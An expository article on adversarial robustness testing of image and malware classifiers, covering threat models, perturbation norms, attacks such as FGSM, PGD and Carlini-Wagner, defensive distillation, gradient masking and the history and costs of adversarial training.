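# Adversarial Robustness Testing and Adversarial Training in Machine Learning Development

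## Adversarial examples and what a robustness test measures

Adversarial robustness testing measures how a machine-learning model behaves on inputs deliberately altered to make it fail. Most of the work concerns classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to assign a label to a new input, such as "malicious" or "legitimate" for a file. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model gives a wrong output, though the correct output has not changed. A faint pattern of pixel changes, for instance, might make a classifier label a photograph of a lorry "ostrich", though the photograph still looks exactly like a lorry. Adversarial training, the best-known defence, generates such inputs during training and trains the model to label them correctly.

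### Test sets and opponents

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set, which consists of labelled inputs kept out of training. That accuracy predicts future performance as long as future inputs come from the same source as the test set. An opponent breaks this condition, as when spammers misspell words that a filter penalises and insert words from legitimate mail, so that the filter receives mail unlike the mail it was tested on. Because a test set weights each kind of input by how often it occurs by chance, inputs that almost never occur by chance barely affect the measured accuracy, even if an opponent could produce one in seconds.

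Researchers were studying such opponents well before deep learning, as Biggio and Roli recount in *Wild Patterns* (2017). In an early case dating from 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked malicious-PDF detectors that count how often each of about 100 keywords occurs in a file's structure (*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, 2017). Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, but adding one is easy, so they allowed their attack only to raise counts. The detectors classified almost all the unaltered test files correctly, yet 5 to 10 added keywords were almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear support vector machine, a classifier that scores a file by a weighted sum of its counts. The crude attack added copies of the keyword that most favoured the label "legitimate" until the count reached its cap, then moved on to the next. *Towards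 Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of PDF attacks, credits the experiments with the first evidence that non-linear malware detectors were also vulnerable at test time.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that changes hard to see by eye can make deep networks misclassify images. For an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest change r that made the network assign l to x + r while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They found such a change for every network and image they tried. For AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs, the average distortion was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps in an 8-bit pixel.

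A small network for handwritten digits misclassified 2% of its test images. Random noise of about the same size as the attack's changes raised the error rate to 2.2%, while the attack's changes raised it to 100%. Szegedy and his co-authors suggested a possible explanation for how a network can generalise so well and still fail on images very close to its test images. Adversarial examples may have such low probability that a test set rarely or never contains one, even though one lies close to virtually every test image. They said they had no deep understanding of how often such inputs occur.

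### The terms of a test

A claim that a model is robust needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that without one, the claim is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). For a malware detector, the only error that matters may be letting a malicious file through.

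For images, researchers usually limit the size of the change, which they measure with a norm. The L0 norm counts how many input values differ. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, which is the straight-line distance. The L∞ norm is the largest difference in any single value. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured by the chosen norm.

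The choice of norm determines which changes a budget allows. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, three per pixel. Shifting every value by 8/255 gives an L0 size of 3,072, an L2 size of 1.74 and an L∞ size of 0.031. Switching a single value from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 in all three norms. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows the faint change to the whole image but not the single bright dot, while an L2 budget of 1 allows the dot but not the faint change. Budgets also have a practical upper limit, because with an L∞ budget of 0.5 an attacker can turn any image uniform grey, and no classifier can then do better than guess.

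Norm budgets are convenient, but they describe some attackers poorly. Someone who writes a malicious PDF needs the exploit to keep working and has no reason to keep the file's changes small. Carlini and colleagues concede that this threat model is highly limited, but defend it because a classifier that fails under small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks. Passing a norm-bounded test, however, does not establish safety against an attacker who ignores the norm.

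A white-box attacker has full access to the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. Keeping the parameters secret is weak protection, because an attacker can compute adversarial examples on a substitute model and then use them against the target, which is called a transfer attack. Against the PDF detectors, Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute on just 100 files, which they labelled by querying the target, and succeeded only slightly less often than with full knowledge. Transfer worked less evenly for the digit networks. Images altered to defeat one network caused an error rate of 26.2% on a network of a different shape trained on the same data, and 5.9% on a network trained on separate data. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, those rates rose to 98% and 43%.

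Three figures summarise a test. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test inputs. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. Suppose a model classifies 950 of 1,000 images correctly, and still classifies 500 of those correctly after an attack. Its clean accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 50%. If the attacker tried only the 950 images that the model originally classified correctly, the attack success rate is 450 out of 950, or 47%. Papers differ on whether to count the 50 images that the model had already misclassified, so the attack success rate is not always one minus the robust accuracy.

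All this concerns attacks that change the inputs of a finished model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls these evasion attacks and treats them separately from poisoning and privacy attacks. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training data or the model itself. Privacy attacks recover information, such as whether a particular record was in the training data. The taxonomy also lists model extraction, in which an attacker uses queries to learn about the model itself, under privacy. Robust accuracy gives no assurance against poisoning or privacy attacks, because the tests used to measure it don't examine the training data or what the model's outputs reveal.

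### The fast gradient sign method

The search that Szegedy and his co-authors used was slow, since it solved an optimisation problem for every image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with one formula, which they derived from a linear model. Such a model multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a label according to whether the total, plus a constant, is above or below zero:

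score = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The attacker adds a change η, and each element of η must stay between −ε and +ε, which is an L∞ budget. The new score is w·x + w·η, so only w·η matters. Each input value contributes its own term wᵢηᵢ, and the attacker can choose each one separately. To push the score up as far as possible, the attacker sets ηᵢ to +ε where the weight is positive and to −ε where it is negative:

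η = ε · sign(w)

Each term then adds ε|wᵢ| to the score. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the score rises by εmn. This increase grows in proportion to n while the budget ε stays fixed, so many changes, each too small to notice, can add up to a large change in the output.

A deep network is not linear. Near any given input, though, its loss J (the error measure that training reduces) has a linear approximation, J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η·∇J. The gradient ∇J lists how fast the loss rises as each input value rises, and it takes the place of w in the argument above. With θ for the model's parameters and y for the correct label, the change that raises the approximated loss the most is

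η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

This attack is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs only one gradient computation, which uses backpropagation, the same procedure that computes gradients during training.

For logistic regression, a linear classifier, the method finds the most damaging change the budget allows. When such a model was trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, the method raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. With the same budget, it caused a neural network to misclassify 89.4% of altered digits. Changes of this size are plainly visible, but the digits are nearly black and white, and people still read them easily. Goodfellow and his co-authors used ε = 0.007 to change the label that GoogLeNet, a photograph classifier, assigned to an image.

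They took these results as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this. Many networks are exactly linear only within small regions of the input space, and the paper found that the path from an image to its FGSM counterpart tends to cross many such regions, significantly more than paths in random directions do. It concludes that the assumption behind the linear explanation is false. That conclusion may be slightly too strong, since adjacent regions can have similar slopes and a count of crossings does not show how much the slope changes. FGSM can still work if the linear explanation is wrong, because it needs only the gradient at x to point in a damaging direction, which it often does on ordinary networks.

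### Random noise and worst-case change

The linear model also makes it possible to calculate how far an attacker outdoes chance. Take the 3,072 values of a small colour image, let every weight have size 0.02, and set ε = 8/255. The worst-case change shifts the score by

(8/255) × 0.02 × 3,072 ≈ 1.93

Now let a coin toss decide, for each value, whether to add or subtract 8/255. The terms mostly cancel. Their expected sum is zero, and since the variances of independent terms add, the standard deviation of the sum is

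(8/255) × 0.02 × √3,072 ≈ 0.035

Both changes alter every value by the same amount and have the same size in all three norms; they differ only in the pattern of signs. The worst case is √3,072, or about 55, times as large as one standard deviation of the noise. (Equal weights make the gap as wide as it can be. If the weights followed a bell curve, the factor would be about 44.)

Suppose an image sits 0.5 on the correct side of the boundary. An attacker can push it across by changing each value by about 2/255, a quarter of the budget. Random signs at the full budget would push it across only if their combined effect landed more than 14 standard deviations from the mean, and the chance of that is below one in 10⁴⁴. A tester could try a million noisy copies, see no errors and record a robust accuracy of 100% for an image that FGSM would defeat in one step. Noise would have to be about 115/255,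 nearly half the range of a pixel, to succeed in one draw out of six.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a general form of this result for the L2 norm. In d dimensions, noise in a random direction must be about √d times as large as the smallest adversarial change to alter the label, up to constant factors and with high probability. The theorem covers linear classifiers and non-linear ones whose decision boundaries curve only slightly. They also considered an attacker who can search only a randomly chosen 1% of the dimensions. This attacker needs a change only about 10 times the minimum, which may still be imperceptible in a large image.

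Experiments agree with the theory. Szegedy and his co-authors added noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, yet a network still labelled 51% of them correctly. The gap between random and adversarial changes also appears with changes that no norm describes well. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) compared random snowfall drawn over photographs with snowflakes optimised by an attack, and the light adversarial snow caused more errors than the heavy random snow. Random noise is also a poor substitute for adversarial examples in training. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel, FGSM still caused an error rate of 86.2%, compared with 89.4% without the noise.

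A noise test is a fair measure of resistance to noise, such as interference in a sensor. It cannot replace a test with an attacker, and it also misses rare accidental failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion trials.

### What a failed attack leaves open

A robustness test is meant to determine, for each test input, whether any change within the budget makes the model fail. An attack searches for such a change. If it finds one, the model is not robust on that input, and anyone can confirm this by running the model on the altered input. If it finds nothing, either no such change exists or the attack missed it, and the result looks the same in both cases. Checking every possible change is infeasible because an image with 3,072 values has 2³⁰⁷² patterns of plus and minus ε alone.

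True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Measured robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a particular attack that stays within the budget. The measured share also includes inputs that the model would misclassify under some allowed change that the attack failed to find. It is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a stronger attack can only lower it.

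Suppose one attack leaves 650 of the same 1,000 images correctly classified, for a measured robust accuracy of 65%, and another leaves 550, for 55%. If only 500 images are classified correctly under both attacks, the best available upper bound on robust accuracy is 50%, and both earlier figures were overestimates. Carlini and his co-authors recommend counting an image as robust only if it is classified correctly under every attack, rather than reporting an average for each attack. Certified robustness uses proofs to establish a lower bound, but these proofs are hard to obtain for large networks.

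In the 2013 experiments on PDF files, neural networks seemed much more robust than support vector machines because the attack stopped after a few steps on most malicious files. It stopped because the networks' scores were almost flat far from the decision boundary, which left the attack with no slope to follow. Biggio and his co-authors then added a term that drew the search towards files resembling legitimate ones, and evasion succeeded far more often. Researchers later named this kind of problem gradient masking, where a property of the model makes gradient attacks fail although adversarial examples still exist. The usual remedy is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence it is meant to defeat.

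Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, explain that any practical attack only approximates the true worst case, so a developer who tunes a model against that attack may improve its score without improving its worst-case performance. Developers can easily make this mistake with FGSM because it needs so little compute. Its inventors meant it to demonstrate a point about linearity, and it takes a single step, while projected gradient descent (PGD), a later attack, takes many. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, say that one reason to publish shared attack code is that when every laboratory writes its own attacks, a high score may come from a robust model or from a weak implementation of the attack.

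## CleverHans and the first defences, 2016–2017

CleverHans, the first shared library of attack code, appeared in October 2016. Its technical report, *cleverhans v0.1* (2016), already warned that weak attack code could produce high robustness scores.

Two versions of the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) gave different results under the same name. The attack alters an image two pixels at a time, at each step picking the pair that does most to favour a target label. As published, it uses gradients of the logits, the raw scores that a network computes before converting them into probabilities. However, its inventors used gradients of the probabilities when they tested a new defence. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, ran both versions on the same network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Both always succeeded,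 but the logit version changed 58 input values on average, while the probability version changed 110. A reader who knew only that a test had used "JSMA" could not tell whether a higher number meant a more robust network or a weaker version of the attack.

### What the library held

CleverHans version 0.1 supplied reference implementations of attacks and adversarial training. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI managed the project with Nicolas Papernot and Ryan Sheatsley of Pennsylvania State University. They named it after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but had learned to read people's faces, and they compared the horse to models that score well on a test set without understanding the task.

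The documentation for CleverHans v1.0.0 describes two tutorials, one on FGSM and one on JSMA, both using MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. In the FGSM tutorial, the user trains a digit classifier in Google's TensorFlow framework, uses the library to compute altered images from the classifier's gradients, and measures the classifier's accuracy on them. The user then makes the classifier more robust with adversarial training.

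By v2.1.0 the library had grown to 11 attacks, and its technical report described a common interface in which a user wrapped a network in a Model class and could then run any Attack class against it. For adversarial training, the library supplied a loss that combined the errors on clean and altered inputs. The maintainers finished v2.1.0 in June 2018, according to the developers' mailing list, *cleverhans dev* on Google Groups.

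The interface left users to decide what to put inside the Model. When someone asked on the list in October 2018 how to handle preprocessing, Goodfellow answered that the easiest way was to include it in the Model's forward computation. If a tester leaves out a preprocessing step, the attack follows the gradients of a different function from the one in use and may fail for that reason alone.

The maintainers also set rules for reporting results. Testers were to use a versioned release of the library, either the latest one or, when comparing results with an earlier publication, the version used there. They were also to name the attack and give every setting that affected it. An example sentence in the v1.0.0 documentation gave "eps" as 0.3, which the v4.0.0 documentation changed to a "max-norm eps" of 0.3. The norm matters because a max-norm limit of 0.3 allows every pixel to change by 0.3.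 For a 784-pixel MNIST image, that permits an L2 change of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, which is 28 times what an L2 limit of 0.3 would allow.

CleverHans 4.0.0, released in 2021, dropped TensorFlow 1 and supported JAX, PyTorch and TensorFlow 2. Attacks, defences and tutorials each had a directory with one subdirectory per framework, and the old code remained in a separate directory. The CleverHans Lab at the University of Toronto took over maintenance.

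The library is now effectively dormant. As of April 2026, the *CleverHans* entry in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, still listed v4.0.0 as the latest release and showed no push to the repository for almost two years. A count from around mid-2025 showed no commits in the preceding year. The documentation still describes the library as under continual development, but the newest PyTorch version it lists as tested is 1.7, from 2020. People still install the library (about 1,700 downloads in one month), and it remains useful as reference code for the older attacks.

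Foolbox, which Jonas Rauber, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge released in 2017, searched for the smallest change that made the model fail on each input, tuning an attack's settings during the search, whereas an FGSM test in CleverHans fixes ε and counts the errors. A tester can use the sizes of these changes to calculate robust accuracy for any budget, as the share of inputs whose smallest known adversarial change exceeds that budget. Like measured robust accuracy, these sizes are only upper bounds on the true values.

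### Label leaking

Meanwhile Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, took adversarial training from small datasets to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained a network called Inception v3 on batches of m = 32 images. In each batch they replaced k = 16 images with adversarial versions, computed afresh from the network's current parameters, and minimised

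Loss = [Σ L(clean images) + λ Σ L(adversarial images)] / [(m − k) + λk]

With λ = 0.3, the adversarial half of the batch carried 23% of the weight in the loss. ε was also drawn at random for each image, up to 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale, because networks trained with a single ε became robust only to that value.

A network trained with FGSM classified 76.6% of clean images correctly and 88.7% of images altered with FGSM at ε = 8. The alterations raised accuracy, so FGSM was not working as an attack on this network.

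They traced this to the label in the FGSM formula. The change is ε · sign(∇J), where J is the loss for the correct label y, so the pattern of pluses and minuses depends on y. Because a single step always builds the pattern in the same simple way, a network trained on enough of these examples can learn to infer the label from the pattern. Kurakin and his co-authors called this label leaking. By their definition, a label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding example made without it.

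The leak disappeared when they switched to a one-step attack that doesn't use the true label and instead moves the image towards the label the network rates least likely. A network trained and tested with this attack scored higher on clean images (77.3%) than on adversarial images at ε = 8 (73.4%), as would be expected without leaking. Iterative attacks didn't cause leaking either, presumably because their output is more varied and harder to predict. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, a 2021 survey, describes the absence of leaking as a significant advantage of PGD for adversarial training.

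Label leaking can also occur without any visible sign. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the adversarially trained MNIST classifier from 2014 and found that it leaked 79 labels among 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed, because the attack caused far more errors than the leaking removed. Robust accuracy above clean accuracy is therefore a sure warning of leaking, but leaking can also occur when robust accuracy is lower.

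### Networks that resisted only one step

Training on the least-likely-label attack prevented label leaking and raised accuracy under that attack at ε = 16 from 29.5% to 73.9%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, to 77.6%. But it barely improved accuracy when Kurakin and his co-authors ran the same attack in many small steps. The adversarially trained network got 1.5% of images right, against 0.7% for a network with no adversarial training. Under an iterative version of FGSM, it did slightly worse than the other network, with 23.2% against 25.9%.

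They were somewhat reassured that iterative attacks transferred poorly between models. Of the FGSM examples that fooled one copy of Inception v3, 56% also fooled a second copy trained separately, compared with 13% for the iterative least-likely-label attack. An attacker without access to the parameters would then have to rely on single-step attacks, which the adversarially trained network appeared to resist.

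Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that this reasoning fails. They tested the same trained network, whose error rate on clean images was 22.0%, with several attacks at ε = 16/256:

| Attack on the adversarially trained Inception v3 | Error rate |
|---|---|
| One step, using the network's own gradient | 26.6% |
| One step, computed on an ordinary Inception v4 and transferred | 36.3% |
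| Two gradient steps | 58.3% |
| A random step, then one gradient step | 64.8% |

An attacker who knew nothing about the network's parameters did better than one who followed its gradient. A random first step away from the image also worked better than a first step along the gradient at that point.

This happens because single-step training only minimises the loss at the one point where FGSM lands, while the developer wants a low loss at every point within the budget. A network can achieve a low loss at that one point by classifying the whole neighbourhood correctly, or by bending the loss surface close to each image so that FGSM misses the damaging inputs. Suppose the loss rises briefly to the left of an image and then drops, while to the right it dips and then climbs steeply. FGSM measures the slope at the image, jumps the full distance to the left and lands where the loss is low, missing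 the damaging input on the right. Because the network's parameters affect the attack as well as the classification, training can lower the loss by weakening the attack.

Several measurements support this account. On an ordinary Inception v3, a single-step attack achieved 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached, compared with only 7% on the adversarially trained network. The trained network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10) but pointed in the wrong direction. Single-step examples computed on the trained network were also weaker against other networks, including undefended ones. If the trained network had only learned to resist a good attack, those examples should have remained strong against other networks.

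The random-step attack gets out of the bent region before it measures the slope:

x′ = x + α · sign(random noise)

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇J(x′, y))

The two steps together stay within ε, and α was ε/2 in these tests. An MNIST network trained on this improved attack classified over 90% of the attack's examples correctly, but only 18.0% of those made with 20 steps of PGD.

Tramèr and his co-authors proposed ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the training examples from other networks whose parameters are fixed. The network being trained cannot influence those examples, so it cannot weaken them. For Inception ResNet v2, the worst error rate under attacks transferred from networks not used in training fell from 34.5% to 27.0%, while the clean error rate rose from 19.8% to 20.2%. The gain applied only to black-box attackers, because an attacker with full access could still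 defeat these networks with iterative or random-step attacks.

### Defensive distillation

The other prominent early defence left the training images alone and changed how the network produced its probabilities. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted distillation, a method for training a small network to imitate a large one. A classifier converts its logits z into probabilities with the softmax function, here with an added constant T called the temperature:

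softmax(z, T)ᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

A high temperature spreads the probability more evenly across the labels. In defensive distillation, the developer trains a first network at a high temperature, often T = 100, and records the probabilities it gives each training image. The developer then trains a second network of the same size to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, and runs it at T = 1 in use. Researchers hoped that softer labels would produce a smoother model that reacted less to small changes in the input.

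Defensive distillation reportedly cut JSMA's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, and shrank the gradients that attacks rely on by a factor of up to 10³⁰. Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016) that the defence also stopped FGSM.

That same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect by the size of the logits. Training at T = 100 divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. In their copy of the defence, the average total size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482. Returning to T = 1 removes the division but leaves the logits large. If the correct label's logit is 5 higher than the next in an ordinary network, the second label's probability is about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, of the first's.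 If the gap is 500, the ratio is e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁻²¹⁷, which a 32-bit number can only store as zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, so an attack that follows it cannot change the input.

Dividing the logits by T again inside the attack restored the gradients. With that change and two smaller ones, JSMA reached its chosen target label on 96.4% of MNIST images, altering 36.4 pixels on average. The same attack had an 86% success rate against an ordinary network, though Carlini and Wagner warn that the comparison is not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

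### The Carlini–Wagner attack

A month later they published a more general attack, which needed no repair for distilled networks. Like the original search by Szegedy and his co-authors, it looks for a small change δ that produces a target label t. It minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

where

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Here Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for label i. The inner difference is the highest logit among the other labels minus the target's logit. While this difference is positive, lowering f raises the target's logit relative to the highest other logit. With κ = 0, f reaches its minimum when the two are equal, and the search then only shrinks the change. With a larger κ, f reaches its minimum only when the target's logit exceeds all others by at least κ. The constant c balances the two terms, and a binary search looks for the smallest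 c for which the attack still succeeds. To keep pixels in range, the attack optimises w after setting x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices of the objective function f. The best found adversarial examples about three times closer to the original inputs than the worst, which was cross-entropy, the training loss that earlier work had mostly used. The f they chose suits distilled networks because it is computed from the logits without the softmax. Making every logit 100 times larger only makes f 100 times larger, which a smaller weight c can offset.

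| | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| JSMA success, MNIST (Papernot and colleagues) | 95.89% | 0.45% |
| JSMA success, CIFAR-10 (Papernot and colleagues) | 87.89% | 5.11% |
| Carlini–Wagner success, both datasets (Carlini and Wagner) | 100% | 100% |
| Mean L2 change needed, MNIST (Carlini and Wagner) | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| Mean L2 change needed, CIFAR-10 (Carlini and Wagner) | 0.33 | 0.60 |

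Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. That is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where distillation nearly doubled the change their attack needed, but the resulting change of 0.60 is still small for an image of 3,072 values. Raising the temperature from 1 to 100, which had cut JSMA's success on MNIST from 91% to 0.5%, had no measurable effect on the distance their attack needed. They could not explain why FGSM still failed on distilled networks after they divided the logits by the temperature. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, a 2018 survey, notes that the defence can be seen as an example of gradient masking.

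### Comparable scores from unsuitable attacks

CleverHans made scores comparable, and Carlini and Wagner used its JSMA code as a baseline after making it 50 times faster without changing its accuracy. But the two v1.0.0 tutorials covered FGSM and JSMA, the same two attacks that distillation had stopped. A developer in late 2016 could have run both on a distilled network, followed every reporting rule and published an excellent, reproducible score, even though small changes would still have fooled the network.

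Developers need separate checks to tell whether an attack suits a model, and some are easy to run. Carlini and Wagner advised developers to find out why an attack fails before crediting the defence. They also suggested raising the attack's confidence parameter, κ, to compute high-confidence adversarial examples on an undefended network, then trying them on the defended one. At κ = 40, every such example transferred to the distilled network, and the test didn't require that network's gradients. Networks trained on single-step attacks would have failed a similar check, because examples transferred from an ordinary network fooled them more often than examples computed from their own gradients.

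## Adversarial training as worst-case optimisation, 2017–2020

Networks trained on single-step attacks in 2016 failed as soon as an attacker took a second step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began by writing down what a robust network should achieve, and then looked for an attack strong enough to train one. Their objective is

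min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where L is the loss, θ the network's parameters, δ the change to the image x, y the correct label and E the average over images. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem: with the parameters fixed, find the change within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the developer's problem: adjust the parameters so that this worst-case loss falls.

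If the worst-case loss were close to zero for every image, no attack within the budget could make the network fail. But attacks can only approximate the worst-case loss, so the method's value depends on how close the approximation is.

### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and his co-authors used projected gradient descent (PGD). For an L∞ budget it works as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the budget, by adding to each pixel a random value between −ε and +ε.
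2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, and move every pixel by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Project back into the budget. If a pixel's total change now exceeds ε, reset the change to ε (or to −ε).
4. Clip the image to valid pixel values, then return to step 2 until K steps are complete.

With ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0–255 scale, the random start might move a pixel from 100 to 107. If the gradient is positive, the next step takes it to 109 and the projection returns it to 108. A pixel that began at 252 could reach 260 within the budget, so clipping limits it to 255.

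Adversarial training runs this attack on every minibatch, the small group of images used for one parameter update:

```
for each epoch:
    for each minibatch (x, y):
        δ = random values between −ε and +ε
        repeat K times:
            g = gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to δ
            δ = clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, +ε)
            δ = clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x
        h = gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ
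        θ = θ − learning_rate · h
```

The last two lines treat δ as a constant, although the δ found by the attack depends on the parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this when δ is an exact maximiser and the loss is smooth. Neither condition quite holds here, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

An attack that follows gradients can stop at a local maximum, where no small move raises the loss even though the loss is higher elsewhere. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended at many widely separated points with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to every attack that uses only gradients. The results make it unlikely that more restarts of PGD would find a much higher maximum, but they cannot rule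 out one that PGD rarely reaches.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ budget | 0.3 (pixels from 0 to 1) | 8 (pixels from 0 to 255) |
| PGD during training | 40 steps of 0.01 | 7 steps of 2 |
| Clean accuracy, standard model | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| Clean accuracy, adversarially trained | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Robust accuracy, FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Robust accuracy, PGD with the training step count | 93.2% | 50.0% |
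| Robust accuracy, strongest PGD tried | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

FGSM alone cut the standard MNIST model's accuracy to 6.4%. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network still misclassified more than half the images under attack, which its developers called far from satisfactory. The adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks also each lost about four percentage points of accuracy when the test attack was stronger than the training attack, so the training attack had missed some damaging changes to the images.

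Robust classification also needed larger networks. A small MNIST network could learn to classify clean digits, but when trained against PGD it gave every image the same label. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and his co-authors made their network's layers ten times wider.

### Why the attack runs inside the training loop

Adversarial examples that are computed once and saved can stop working as the model's weights change, so training on a saved set takes less computation but can leave the model open to new attacks. For example, suppose a linear classifier has two inputs with weights (1, 1), a positive score means the correct label, and ε = 0.1. The worst change lowers both inputs by 0.1 and the score by 0.2. Training on that saved change could move the weights to (1, −1), provided they still separate the classes. The saved change would then have no effect on the score, since −0.1 + 0.1 = 0, but an attacker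 could still reduce it by 0.2 by lowering the first input and raising the second.

Running the attack again after every update prevents this. The worst change always lowers the margin by ε(|w₁| + |w₂|), whatever the signs of the weights, so training can reduce the damage only by making the classifier less sensitive relative to its margin. Ensemble adversarial training still has the problem, because the examples it takes from other networks do not change with the network being trained.

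Adversarial training needs an attack that is less easily misled than a single gradient step. Networks that Mądry and his co-authors trained on FGSM examples with large budgets showed no robustness to PGD. With small budgets, the loss was often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD. PGD is harder to mislead because it starts from a new random point each time and recomputes the gradient after every step.

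### The cost of K + 1 passes

Each PGD step takes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute its gradient. The parameter update takes one more of each. An update with K attack steps therefore takes about K + 1 passes in each direction, compared with one in standard training, so K = 7 requires about eight times as much computation. Adding processors does not remove the delay entirely, because each attack step depends on the one before.

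Measured training times roughly agree. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reported that standard training on CIFAR-10 took 780 minutes, while training with seven PGD steps took 5,418 minutes, about 6.9 times as long. An earlier group had used 30 steps and 128 GPUs to train a robust ImageNet classifier, which took 31 times as much computation as standard training.

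The "free" method uses one backward pass to compute the gradients for both the parameters and the pixels. The developer updates both, then repeats the same minibatch m times, so that each image receives m attack steps. Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total work unchanged. The change δ carries over from one minibatch to the next as a starting point. Each attack step is slightly out of date, however, because the parameters change at the same time as the pixels.

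With m = 8, free training took 785 minutes on CIFAR-10. It reached 86.0% clean accuracy and 46.3% robust accuracy against 20-step PGD with ten restarts, compared with 87.3% and 45.5% for the network trained with seven-step PGD. On ImageNet, with ε = 2/255 and m = 4, it reached 43% robust accuracy in under 50 hours on four GPUs. At ε = 4/255, it reached 31.8%, compared with 36.3% for two-step PGD training, which took 3.5 times the computation. Free training remains in use as a substitute for PGD training, for example in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

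### Fast training with a single step

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that free training worked mainly because its attack started from a non-zero perturbation. They went back to FGSM and added a random start drawn uniformly from the whole perturbation budget, a step of 1.25ε and a projection back into the budget. Each update needs two forward and backward passes. Tramèr et al. had already tried a random first step, but with a more restricted start and a shorter gradient step. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, networks trained with the earlier method averaged 34.6% robust accuracy over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 36 points, while those trained with the new method averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation of less than one point.

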